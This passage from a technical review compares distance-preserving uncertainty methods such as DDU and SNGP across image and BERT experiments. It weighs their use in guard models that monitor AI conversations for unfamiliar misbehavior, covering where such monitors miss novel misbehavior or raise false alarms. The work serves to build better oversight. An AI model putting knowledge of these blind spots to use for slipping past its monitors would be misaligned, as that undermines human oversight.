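DDU beats the other single networks on all three sets, though its lead over SNGP on CIFAR-100 is only 0.2 points. So the special output layers don't seem necessary, at least on these tests.

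The size of DDU's advantage on larger tasks is less certain. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers tend to mistake them for familiar ones. The 2021 preprint reports an AUROC of 59.4% for DDU and 50.7% for softmax entropy. The published version reports 71.3% and 51.4%, with the same classification accuracy. DDU's lead grows from about 9 points to about 20 between the two versions, without an obvious explanation.

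### Removing spectral normalization

The appendix to the preprint repeats the experiment without spectral normalization. The table gives the AUROC for the same Wide ResNet, scored with softmax entropy or with DDU's Gaussians.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Softmax, without | Softmax, with | Gaussians, without | Gaussians, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 94.4% | 94.1% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
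| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 89.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 77.4% | 85.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 83.1% |

On the two harder tests for CIFAR-10, about four-fifths of DDU's gain over softmax comes from the Gaussians and the rest from spectral normalization. On house numbers, each contributes about half. Mukhoti and colleagues call the effect of spectral normalization minimal and suggest that the residual connections matter more. That is a fair reading of the CIFAR-10 results but not of the last row, where spectral normalization adds 5 points and the Gaussians do worse than softmax without it.

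Their evidence about residual connections comes from VGG-16, which has none. On VGG-16, spectral normalization changed the Gaussians' AUROC by less than half a point in every test. This fits the theory, because spectral normalization provides no lower bound without residual connections. VGG-16 was also worse than the Wide ResNet at detecting unfamiliar images, but it was less accurate on CIFAR-10 (93.6%, against 96.0%) and differs in many ways besides lacking residual connections.

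Mukhoti and colleagues also illustrate feature collapse with clear and ambiguous digits as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. The Gaussians' AUROC was 71% on a small older network called LeNet, 89% on VGG-16 and 99.9% on a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization. Because the architecture and the normalization change together, we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from distance preservation. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on the same digits with and without spectral normalization, and it scored 99% in both cases.

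### An independent ablation

Steger and colleagues ran a cleaner test while developing a different method, which trains several output layers to disagree on unfamiliar images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with either no limit on how much each layer could stretch its input, a limit of 3, or a limit of 7. They averaged the AUROC scores over five runs.

| Method and limit | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Textures | House numbers |
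|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU, no limit | 89.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| DDU, limit 3 | 89.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| DDU, limit 7 | 89.0% | 89.2% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| SNGP, no limit | 86.5% | 83.9% | 98.2% | 87.0% |
| SNGP, limit 3 | 88.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| SNGP, limit 7 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 98.2% | 86.3% |

Steger and colleagues conclude that spectral normalization has little effect on a network with residual connections, which is right for DDU and their own method but not for SNGP. With SNGP, limiting each layer's stretch to a factor of 3 raised scores by 7 points on house numbers and 4 on Tiny ImageNet, but lowered them by 2 on textures. A limit of 7 gave nearly the same results as no limit, as one would expect if the layers rarely stretched anything that much.

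Spectral normalization helps SNGP but not DDU, possibly because it changes the scale of the representations. SNGP's similarity function, or kernel, has a fixed width, so two representations 1 unit apart always have a similarity of 0.61. If the network stretches everything tenfold, they are 10 units apart and their similarity is practically zero, so SNGP treats even familiar test images as unfamiliar. DDU's Gaussians measure deviations relative to the spread of the training data, so a uniform stretch cancels out. If this is the reason, spectral normalization helps SNGP by keeping distances in the range its output layer can use, and a better choice of kernel width might do the same. Nobody seems to have run that comparison here, so this explanation remains a guess.

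### New classes and CIFAR-100

Steger and colleagues also compared the methods on the larger Wide ResNet, where DDU did less well than Mukhoti and colleagues had reported. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DDU was still excellent on obviously foreign images, scoring 98.6% on house numbers and 97.6% on textures, against 93.5% and 89.2% for softmax entropy. It lost this advantage on images that resemble the familiar ones but show other classes, scoring 89.0% on CIFAR-100 and 89.1% on Tiny ImageNet, slightly below softmax entropy at 89.7% and 89.3%. SNGP did no better than softmax on either dataset, while an ensemble of five networks did (91.6% and 90.6%).

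This qualifies the favorable rating that Gillis and Trappenberg give distance-preserving methods in their 2026 survey. These methods help least with new classes, and most of the withheld misbehavior in MOOD resembles new classes more than foreign images.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of 83.1% for DDU on Tiny ImageNet, while Steger and colleagues report 54.1%, barely above guessing. Both used a Wide ResNet with about 81% accuracy. The covariance matrices may explain the difference. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the network's representation has 640 dimensions. A covariance matrix computed from 500 points has a rank of at most 499, so each class has at least 141 directions in which the estimated variance is exactly zero. The software adds a small constant to the variances, and this constant determines how much a deviation in those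 directions counts, so two implementations of the same method can give very different scores.

A guard model has only two labels and usually thousands of examples for each, so its covariance estimates would be more accurate. But its representations also have thousands of dimensions, and a developer who fits a separate Gaussian to a small class of known failures could run into the same problem.

### Familiarity and correctness

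Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, instead asked whether these methods' uncertainty scores indicate which predictions are wrong when the data gradually change. They call this calibration, though the word more often means that a network's confidence matches its accuracy. They measured it by the AUROC for separating a network's wrong predictions from its right ones.

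For photographs, they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs and scenes from a driving simulator in which the sun slowly set or the rain grew heavier.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street photographs, corrupted | Simulated dusk and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
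| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| DUQ | 77.3% | training failed | training failed | training failed |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DDU | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |

DDU comes last in every column. In the driving simulator its score is below 50%, so the pixels it rated as unfamiliar were slightly more likely to be labeled correctly. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beats softmax entropy. That claim is true for the first three columns but not quite for the fourth.

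DDU can be the best detector in one paper and the worst in another because the two papers judge its response to corrupted photographs differently. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and counted it as a success when DDU rated a corrupted photograph as less familiar than a clean one. Postels and colleagues counted the same response as a failure if the network still recognized the object. DDU probably behaves much the same way in both papers, reacting whether or not the corruption affects the network's answer.

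For a monitor, the equivalent might be a harmless conversation full of spelling mistakes. The guard model may classify it correctly, and a distance score may still flag it for review. Postels and colleagues' results are a good reason not to use distance alone to decide when a guard model's verdict is wrong. They are weaker evidence on whether distance can find new kinds of misbehavior, because all their images show familiar classes.

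Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of each method's regularization, using networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. If the scores were informative because the networks preserved distances, preserving them more strictly should help. For DUQ, the correlation between penalty strength and calibration was −0.83, so a stronger penalty made calibration worse. For spectral normalization, the correlation was negative with DDU (−0.30) and positive with SNGP (0.58). Only MIR showed a clear positive trend (0.76). It trains the network to reconstruct the input from its hidden features, which preserves information without fixing any distance.

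The network in this experiment was small, with three hidden layers of 100 units. If it had no residual connections, spectral normalization couldn't have given it a lower bound on the distances between inputs' representations, and the weak correlations for DDU and SNGP would be unsurprising. MIR's advantage didn't carry over to the larger tests, where it did about as well as softmax entropy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and worse on the other three.

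### Better detection from more tightly collapsed classes

A very simple change to DDU improves it while breaking the rule it was built on. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes scaling each representation to length one before the output layer, a step known as L2 normalization:

$$z \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

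Scaling each representation to unit length doesn't preserve distances. The representations $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ are 5 units apart, and both become $(0.6, 0.8)$. Any difference only in length is lost before the output layer.

Detection still improved. The experiments compared normalized networks with DDU networks trained for three to six times as long. Each setting used 15 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10.

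| Network | Unfamiliar images | DDU, 350 passes | With L2 normalization, 60 or 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-50 | House numbers | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet | 89.4% | 91.5% |

With L2 normalization, the average AUROC rose in five of the six comparisons, and the lowest AUROC among the 15 networks rose in all six. Neural collapse also set in much sooner. After 60 passes, a measure of within-class variation relative to between-class variation was 0.17 with L2 normalization and 2.69 without it.

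The paper also ablates spectral normalization, again on ResNet-18 networks trained for 60 passes and tested on house numbers. Without L2 normalization, adding spectral normalization raised the average AUROC by 1.3 or 2.3 points, depending on other details of the network. With L2 normalization, it changed the average by +0.2 or −0.6 points. The highest average, 94.4%, came from networks with L2 normalization and no spectral normalization.

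These results count against the version of the collapse account in which detectors fail because training squeezes each class into a tight cluster. They leave open the other version, in which detectors fail because new inputs overlap with the clusters.

These results don't establish that neural collapse *causes* better detection. Over a whole training run, one measure of collapse, where lower values mean more collapse, had a correlation of −0.89 with AUROC. Some correlation was bound to appear, because a network that has barely begun to learn shows little collapse and also detects poorly. The correlation vanished from pass 150 onward. The paper does not present neural collapse as a full explanation.

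### Reading an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss did not change how the network is trained. They suspected that an earlier layer might still have features that the last layer had discarded, so they attached the detector to an earlier layer and called this a probabilistic skip connection.

The difficulty is choosing the layer. Early layers keep nearly everything but don't organize it usefully, and late layers may have lost too much. For each layer, Jimenez and Katzfuss compute the share of the variance that lies within classes,

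$$r = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{\text{within}}}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

They treat a layer as collapsed if $r$ is below 0.2. From the rest, they choose the layer where assigning each image to the nearest class mean gives the highest accuracy. This requires only familiar data, so a developer could do it without knowing what the new failures will look like. The full covariance matrix for one layer of a ResNet-50 would be 131,072 by 131,072, so they compress the chosen layer's output. They then fit Gaussians to the result, as DDU does.

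In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. The same network trained without it collapsed earlier, but several of its layers before the collapse had $r$ above 0.2 and were nearly as accurate as the final layer. So the ordinary network lost the variation only in its later layers.

The detection results are promising, but they all come from one test, telling digits from clothing. On VGG-16, where spectral normalization has no theoretical basis, moving the detector to an earlier layer raised the AUROC from 93% to 100%. On ResNet-18, the AUROC was 99% at both the last layer and the earlier one, and also at the last layer of a network with spectral normalization. Because the test is easy, these three results had almost no room to differ.

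If the VGG-16 result holds up on harder tests, it supports the idea that late layers lose useful features and weakens the case for retraining the network to prevent that loss. It also fits poorly with the results for L2 normalization, which improves detection while producing the tightly clustered classes that the rule for choosing a layer avoids. Variation within familiar classes is probably a rough guide at best, because it doesn't show where the network will map an unfamiliar input.

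A developer could try this on a guard model with little compute by fitting the same Mahalanobis detector to each layer and choosing a layer using only familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues found that the guard model's last-layer activations worked better than the pretrained model's, but that comparison doesn't rule out an earlier layer working better still.

### The objection that distance is the wrong question

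The experiments so far compare ways of measuring how far an input lies from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no such measurement is reliable if the features come from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. A developer wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but the detector measures whether the input's features are unusual. An input from a different distribution may share the features that the classifier learned, and a familiar input may lie far from the rest for reasons that don't matter.

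Their simplest demonstration is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested on dogs. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the model's representations of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

Li and colleagues next tested how much of the problem better scores could fix. For each of four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On the more difficult sets, even the oracle couldn't separate the two cleanly, and the researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features.

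"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose the familiar images form a ball and the unfamiliar ones form a shell around it. A linear classifier does no better than guessing, but distance from the center separates them perfectly. The oracle's error is reasonable evidence that the features overlap, but a more flexible classifier might reduce that error.

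The other part of the experiment concerns features that are present but obscured by others. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar images together, then computed Mahalanobis distance using only the leading components, choosing whichever number from 32 to 256 worked best. The AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. This closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers among the four networks.

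In the two-feature example, 510 ordinary dimensions hid a large deviation in the same way. In general, if an input deviates by $\delta$ standard deviations in one of $n$ independent, normally distributed directions, the gap between its squared distance and the familiar average, in standard deviations, is roughly

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

A deviation of 6 scores 1.1 with 512 directions and 4.5 with the right 32, so the same input goes from hard to spot to obvious without any change to the network.

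But the developer has to know which 32 components to choose. When Li and colleagues chose components using one unfamiliar dataset, detection improved on that dataset and got worse on others. A developer who could choose the right components for a new kind of misbehavior would already have examples of it, and could train the monitor on them.

Distance preservation only partly answers the first half of the objection. A true lower bound would keep a dog's representation distinct from a cat's. But because the bound applies to pixel distance, it wouldn't require the dog to be any farther from the cats than the cats are from each other. Consistent with this, spectral normalization usually improved DDU by half a point or less in experiments on new classes that look like the familiar ones. The one clear exception was on CIFAR-100.

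For the second half, preserving distances probably makes matters worse, because a network that keeps irrelevant differences will raise false alarms about some of them. MOOD's false alarms on Swahili came from a guard model that was not constrained to preserve distances. In the calculation above, every irrelevant direction the network keeps adds to $n$ and shrinks the gap for an input that deviates in an important direction.

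Li and colleagues go further and argue that larger models, more data, ensembles and training on sample outliers don't fix the mismatch. They are right that none of these guarantees a fix. But a proxy can be useful without a guarantee, and DDU's results on foreign images are good evidence of that. A monitor only needs to send the right conversations to a reviewer, and it can do that without establishing that they come from a different distribution.

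### What the methods cost

The table shows the measured effects of distance preservation on accuracy, calibration and speed in image classifiers. The accuracy and calibration figures come from Mukhoti and colleagues. Calibration here means how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. They measured it after temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a single number chosen to improve that match. The timings for DUQ and SNGP come from the papers that introduced those methods.

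| Cost | Softmax | DUQ | SNGP | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 94.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | training failed | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Calibration error, Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Calibration error, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 4.3% | training failed | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Extra time per prediction | none | about 25% | 33% to 60% | none measured |

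DDU has very little downside by these measures. SNGP lost 3 points of accuracy with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, but Mukhoti and colleagues used its published settings, and tuning might have reduced the loss. Steger and colleagues found almost no loss with the Wide ResNet (80.7%, against 80.8% for the ordinary network).

In the published DDU paper, labeling the pixels of an image took 264 milliseconds with DDU and 275 with an ordinary network. DDU does slightly more work than the ordinary network, so its faster time must be noise. An ensemble of three networks took 876 milliseconds. Storing the Gaussians can take a lot of memory when there are many classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 1,000 covariance matrices contain about 4.2 billion numbers, or half that if the software exploits their symmetry. A guard model with two labels and 4,096 features would need only 34 million.

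The gradient penalty makes DUQ's training about five times slower. Probabilistic skip connections avoid retraining. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, they reduced calibration error from 2.3% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Part of the calibration gain may come from the new output layer that Jimenez and Katzfuss fitted at the same time.

**Tuning.** In experiments by Steger and colleagues, raising SNGP's limit from 3 to 7 lowered its AUROC on house numbers by 8 points but left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 95.0%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop. The SNGP papers advise taking the smallest limit that doesn't hurt accuracy, which would have favored 3 over 7.

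Random starting weights also affect the results. The 15 DDU networks in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse* that used ResNet-50 and trained for 350 passes differed only in these weights, yet their AUROC on house numbers ranged from 90.3% to 98.7%. Their accuracy varied much less, from 93.0% to 94.6%. L2 normalization narrowed the AUROC range to 92.7% to 95.5%, raising the lowest score but reducing the highest.

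False alarms are the drawback that matters most for a monitor, and these studies measure them least. They report AUROC, which doesn't fix a threshold. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images followed normal curves of equal width, DDU's AUROC of 91.3% on CIFAR-100 would mean catching about 34% of the unfamiliar images at a 1% false positive rate, and softmax entropy's 89.4% would mean catching about 29%. Real scores can have much longer tails than normal curves, so the true figures could be lower.

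The results of Postels and colleagues come nearest to a direct measurement, suggesting that DDU often rates images as unfamiliar when the network still labels them correctly. The mathematics also supports the suspicion that preserving distances increases such alarms by keeping irrelevant features. The ablations don't test this because they compare networks with and without spectral normalization only on images that a detector is supposed to flag. Testing it would require running both networks on harmless images from an unfamiliar source, with the threshold fixed in advance, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili conversations.

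## Distance preservation in transformer language models

Guard models are transformers, and a transformer is also a residual network. Each layer adds the output of an attention branch to its input, then does the same with a feedforward branch. If every branch scaled distances by a factor below 1, the argument behind SNGP would apply, and no layer could merge two different inputs. Liu and colleagues say their method suits transformers. But keeping that factor below 1 is much harder in a language model than in an image network, and they don't try to do it in their own text experiment.

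### What counts as distance between two texts

Spectral normalization works on distances between arrays of numbers. A language model replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector, so a text of $N$ tokens becomes a matrix with $N$ rows. Straight-line distance between these matrices can be as poor a guide to meaning as distance between pixels. Changing "the refund was issued" to "the refund was refused" reverses the meaning but changes only one row. Adding "today" to the start of the sentence hardly affects the meaning but moves every word down a row, so nearly every row changes.

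Two texts of different lengths have no straight-line distance between them unless the shorter one is padded. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of token vectors into another. It handles different lengths but ignores word order unless the vectors encode position. Liu and colleagues (2022) say that the distance between two sentences should reflect their meaning rather than the number of edited tokens, but spectral normalization doesn't use a distance based on meaning.

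The lower bound applies to the whole final matrix, but a monitor usually reads only one row, such as the last token's. If every branch outputs zero, the network returns its input unchanged and preserves all distances perfectly. But the last row then contains only the last token's embedding, so any two conversations that end in the same token get the same representation. Tighter limits on the branches bring a network closer to this extreme. A guard model needs attention to carry information into the row that the detector reads, and a bound on the whole matrix doesn't ensure that.

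### Attention can stretch distances without limit

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product attention, the standard form, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The reason is visible when each token is a single number. Attention replaces token $x_i$ with a weighted average of all the tokens:

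$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}$$

where $a$ comes from the learned weights. If $x_i = 0$, all the tokens get equal weight, and the output changes with $x_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac{1}{N}$$

With $a = 1$ and three tokens at 0, $s$ and $-s$, the rate is 1 when $s$ is 1, about 67 when $s$ is 10, and about 6,667 when $s$ is 100. When the other tokens are far apart, moving the first one slightly shifts most of the weight onto one of them. Spectral normalization can reduce $a$, but it doesn't limit how far apart the tokens are.

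*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) plays down the problem on the grounds that a real model has a finite set of possible inputs and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set. Both points are true, but the residual argument needs a constant below 1, not just a finite one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the known bounds on the constant grow with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors.

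Kim and colleagues propose an alternative called L2 attention, which bases its weights on squared distances between tokens instead of dot products. It also uses one weight matrix where standard attention uses separate ones for the two tokens it compares. They prove that L2 attention stretches distances by at most a product of weight norms times

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}\,\left(4\,\phi^{-1}(N-1) + 1\right), \qquad \phi(x) = x\,e^{x+1}$$

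where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the branch. With $d = 64$, this factor is about 5.9 for a text of 32 tokens and 187 for one of 4,096 tokens. To guarantee a stretch below 1 on the longer text, a developer would have to keep the product of weight norms below 1/187. Attention would then have very little influence, although it is the only part of the network that can bring information from earlier tokens into the last row. The bound is a worst case, so a looser limit might work in practice, but it would come without the guarantee.

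### The accuracy cost of an enforced bound

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes transformers whose weights stay within set limits throughout training, which guarantees an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch distances. On internet text, a 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline raised the bound to $10^{264}$, which is too large to be useful in practice. The network's actual stretch is probably far smaller, because such bounds assume that the worst case happens in every layer at once.

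In a network of plain residual branches, a tight upper bound on how much the network can stretch distances also implies a lower bound on how much of each distance it keeps. If 24 branches share the same limit and the overall upper bound is 10, each branch can multiply distances by at most 0.10, and the network keeps at least 8% of any distance. An upper bound near 10 is therefore in the range where a distance guarantee would be meaningful, but the language model lost nearly half its accuracy in that range. Better training methods may reduce this drop. The same paper reports that replacing AdamW, a common optimizer, with the newer Muon gave equal performance with a smaller upper bound.

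Guard models raise another problem, because developers build them from pretrained weights that nobody kept within such limits. If a pretrained matrix stretches some direction tenfold, rescaling its largest stretch to 0.95 cuts the layer's output by more than 90%, and the next layer receives inputs unlike any it was trained on. With LoRA, a developer could easily limit the spectral norm of the addition $\Delta W$ to a pretrained matrix $W$ instead. If the limit is $c$, then

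$$\|(W + \Delta W)x - Wx\| \le c\,\|x\|$$

This keeps the layer close to its pretrained version, so it may help preserve whatever distances the pretrained model had, but it doesn't impose the bi-Lipschitz condition.

### How much of BERT did SNGP constrain?

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT-Base, a 2018 language model from Google with about 110 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model to recognize the 150 intents in CLINC150, then tested whether it could flag requests that matched none of them. The table combines results from their 2020 and 2022 papers, and each network's figures are averages over ten runs.

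| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR | Calibration error | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 89.7% | 75.7% | 2.4% | 10.4 ms |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 92.2% | 73.3% | 3.7% | 17.4 ms |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 94.1% | 83.1% | 7.5% | 18.9 ms |
| Both (SNGP) | 96.6% | 96.9% | 88.0% | 1.4% | 17.4 ms |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 97.5% | 96.4% | 86.2% | 1.3% | 84.5 ms |

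SNGP detects unfamiliar requests slightly better than the ensemble and takes about a fifth of the time. This is weaker evidence for distance preservation in a transformer than it first appears, because Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalization to only one layer, the pooler, with a limit of 0.95, according to the appendices to both papers. The pooler is a dense layer that processes the final vector of a special classification token before the output layer. It contains about 590,000 weights, or roughly 0.5% of the network. The attention and feedforward branches had no limit.

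The pooler also has no residual connection. It computes $\tanh(Wh + b)$, so limiting $W$ to 0.95 makes it shrink every distance by at least 5%, with no lower bound on the distance that remains. The theorem that justifies SNGP doesn't apply to any part of this network.

Liu and colleagues say they did not constrain the other layers because pretrained BERT already preserves distances well and further constraints might harm accuracy and calibration. They may be right about the pretrained model, though they report no measurement of its distances. But they then fine-tuned those layers, and fine-tuning can degrade features, as Chen and colleagues found with RoBERTa.

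### Which part produced the gain

The Gaussian process layer alone raises AUROC by 4.4 points, and adding spectral normalization raises it by another 2.8. AUPR rises by 7.4 points and then by another 4.9. But spectral normalization without the Gaussian process lowers AUPR by 2.4 points and accuracy by 1.1. Normalizing the pooler seems to help mainly by giving the Gaussian process better inputs.

One possible mechanism is saturation of the pooler's tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. If large weights produce the values 3 and 4 for two requests, tanh maps them to 0.995 and 0.999, only 0.004 apart. With weights a tenth as large, the values are 0.3 and 0.4, and the outputs are 0.089 apart. Limiting the pooler's weights could therefore keep requests distinguishable in this layer. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the limit would not help if an earlier layer had already merged the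 requests.

Differences in training length and learning rate may also confound the comparison. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned SNGP for 40 passes through the data, at a lower learning rate, and cite 150 passes for the original BERT model. They don't state which schedule they used for the two partial versions. Negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes, is between 3.56 and 3.59 for the ordinary network and both partial versions, but only 1.22 for SNGP. That pattern would fit if only SNGP had the shorter schedule, in which case some of its advantage could come from less training.

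It is also unclear which detection score produced the BERT results, because the two papers describe different scores but report identical results. The later paper probably reused results from the earlier one, whose Dempster-Shafer score can be unfair to an ordinary network.

Spectral normalization should take no extra time after training, because a developer can store the rescaled weights, but BERT with only this change is 67% slower than ordinary BERT. Some of the delay probably comes from the implementation.

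### Later tests of the output layer

Gillis and Trappenberg classify SNGP as a last-layer method, which fits its use on text well. Muñoz, Huertas-García and colleagues (2024) used it this way in *Uncertainty Quantification for Transformer Models for Dark-Pattern Detection*. Dark patterns are deceptive interface designs, such as "Hurry! Only 2 left in stock". They compared an SNGP output layer with an ordinary dense one on five pretrained models, using 2,356 short texts from websites, half of them dark patterns.

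| Model | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, SNGP | Time, dense | Time, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 95.5% | 95.7% | 27 ms | 30 ms |
| Nomic Embed | 95.6% | 95.8% | 17 ms | 18 ms |
| Mamba 370M (not a transformer) | 92.4% | 90.0% | 70 ms | 59 ms |
| Llama 2 7B, frozen | 92.1% | 88.7% | 150 ms | 155 ms |
| Mistral 7B, frozen | 94.1% | 61.7% | 125 ms | 132 ms |

On BERT-Large and Nomic Embed, accuracy differs by about one text in a test set of roughly 470. The two largest models take 4% to 6% longer, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a guard model.

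The collapse in accuracy on Mistral is more worrying. Muñoz and colleagues lacked the memory to fine-tune the two large models, so they trained only the output layers. The dense version had 4.2 million trainable weights and the SNGP version had 1,024, so the comparison was unequal. SNGP's similarity function also has a fixed width. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues found that the width hardly mattered and suggested that the hidden layers adapt to it during training, which frozen layers can't do. A developer who adds an SNGP layer to frozen activations, as in an activation probe, may therefore need to tune the width or rescale the activations first.

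The study's uncertainty results are weak too. If SNGP's variance indicated which predictions to distrust, accuracy should be lower on the most uncertain tenth of the texts than on the least uncertain tenth. On BERT-Large it was 95.7% on both, and on Nomic Embed it was 97.9% on both. The variance therefore failed to single out mistakes on these models, though Muñoz and colleagues interpret the matching figures as stability. Each tenth has only about 47 texts, so the study could have missed a small effect. On Mistral, accuracy was higher on the most uncertain texts (68.1%) than on the least uncertain (57.4%). The study did not test SNGP on unfamiliar kinds of text.

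*SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) introduces a faster Gaussian process layer and tests it, again on CLINC150, with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The layer represents each feature with up to $2^L + 1$ basis functions, but only $L + 2$ are active for any one input. With $L = 7$, it computes 9 functions instead of 129. It reached an AUROC of 85.9% on unfamiliar requests, compared with 84.9% and 84.1% for two older Gaussian process layers. Training took 3.4 minutes per pass, compared with 6.2 and 9.4 for the older layers. Accuracy on familiar requests was about 95% for all three.

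SIKA-GP changes the output layer, not the encoder, so the experiment doesn't test distance preservation. It also doesn't include an ordinary softmax layer for comparison, so it can't show how much a Gaussian process helps. All three AUROC scores are below the 89.7% that Liu and colleagues report for ordinary BERT. Because the models and training differ, this doesn't show that the Gaussian process made detection worse, but it does suggest that such a layer doesn't guarantee good detection. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to combine their layer with LoRA, the fine-tuning method used for MOOD's guard models.

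### A test for guard models

None of these experiments uses a guard model or withholds a kind of misbehavior from training. A direct test would train four versions of one pretrained model on the same safety labels: an ordinary guard, one with a Gaussian process output, one with a distance constraint on its hidden layers, and one with both. Each version should be trained on the same schedule with several random seeds. MOOD already supplies suitable training data and seven withheld kinds of misbehavior.

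The constraint has to reach the attention and feedforward layers, and the researchers should check that it works. For many pairs of conversations, they could measure the distance between the two conversations in the pretrained model and in the fine-tuned guard, using the same row that the detector reads. If the constrained guard shrinks these distances as much as the ordinary one does, its results would tell us nothing about distance preservation. Some pairs should differ only in a short passage, such as an honest and a false report of a failed tool call, because a large average distance could be due entirely to differences in topic.

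Each version then needs its own threshold, set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. With only 1,000 such conversations, the threshold depends on about ten of them, and the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 20,000, the range narrows to roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. At these thresholds, the researchers would measure recall on familiar misbehavior and on each withheld kind. They would also measure false alarms on harmless inputs that are new to the monitor, such as unfamiliar languages, document formats and correctly working tools.

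Settings must be chosen using familiar data alone. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues chose the spectral norm limit and the Gaussian process amplitude by measuring negative log-likelihood on held-out familiar data. The best amplitude was 0.1 for CLINC150, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for bacterial DNA, so a value copied from another task could be badly wrong for a guard model.

Results also depend on the detector. In the 2022 paper's tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 89.1% on an ordinary network and 89.2% with spectral normalization, but only 76.7% with a Gaussian process output and 74.2% with full SNGP. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, raised the AUROC for full SNGP to 89.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian process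 versions had kept background features that interfered with the ordinary distance. A guard model with an SNGP output could therefore do badly with MOOD's Mahalanobis detector even if it had kept every useful feature, so the test should include ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distance as well as SNGP's own uncertainty score.

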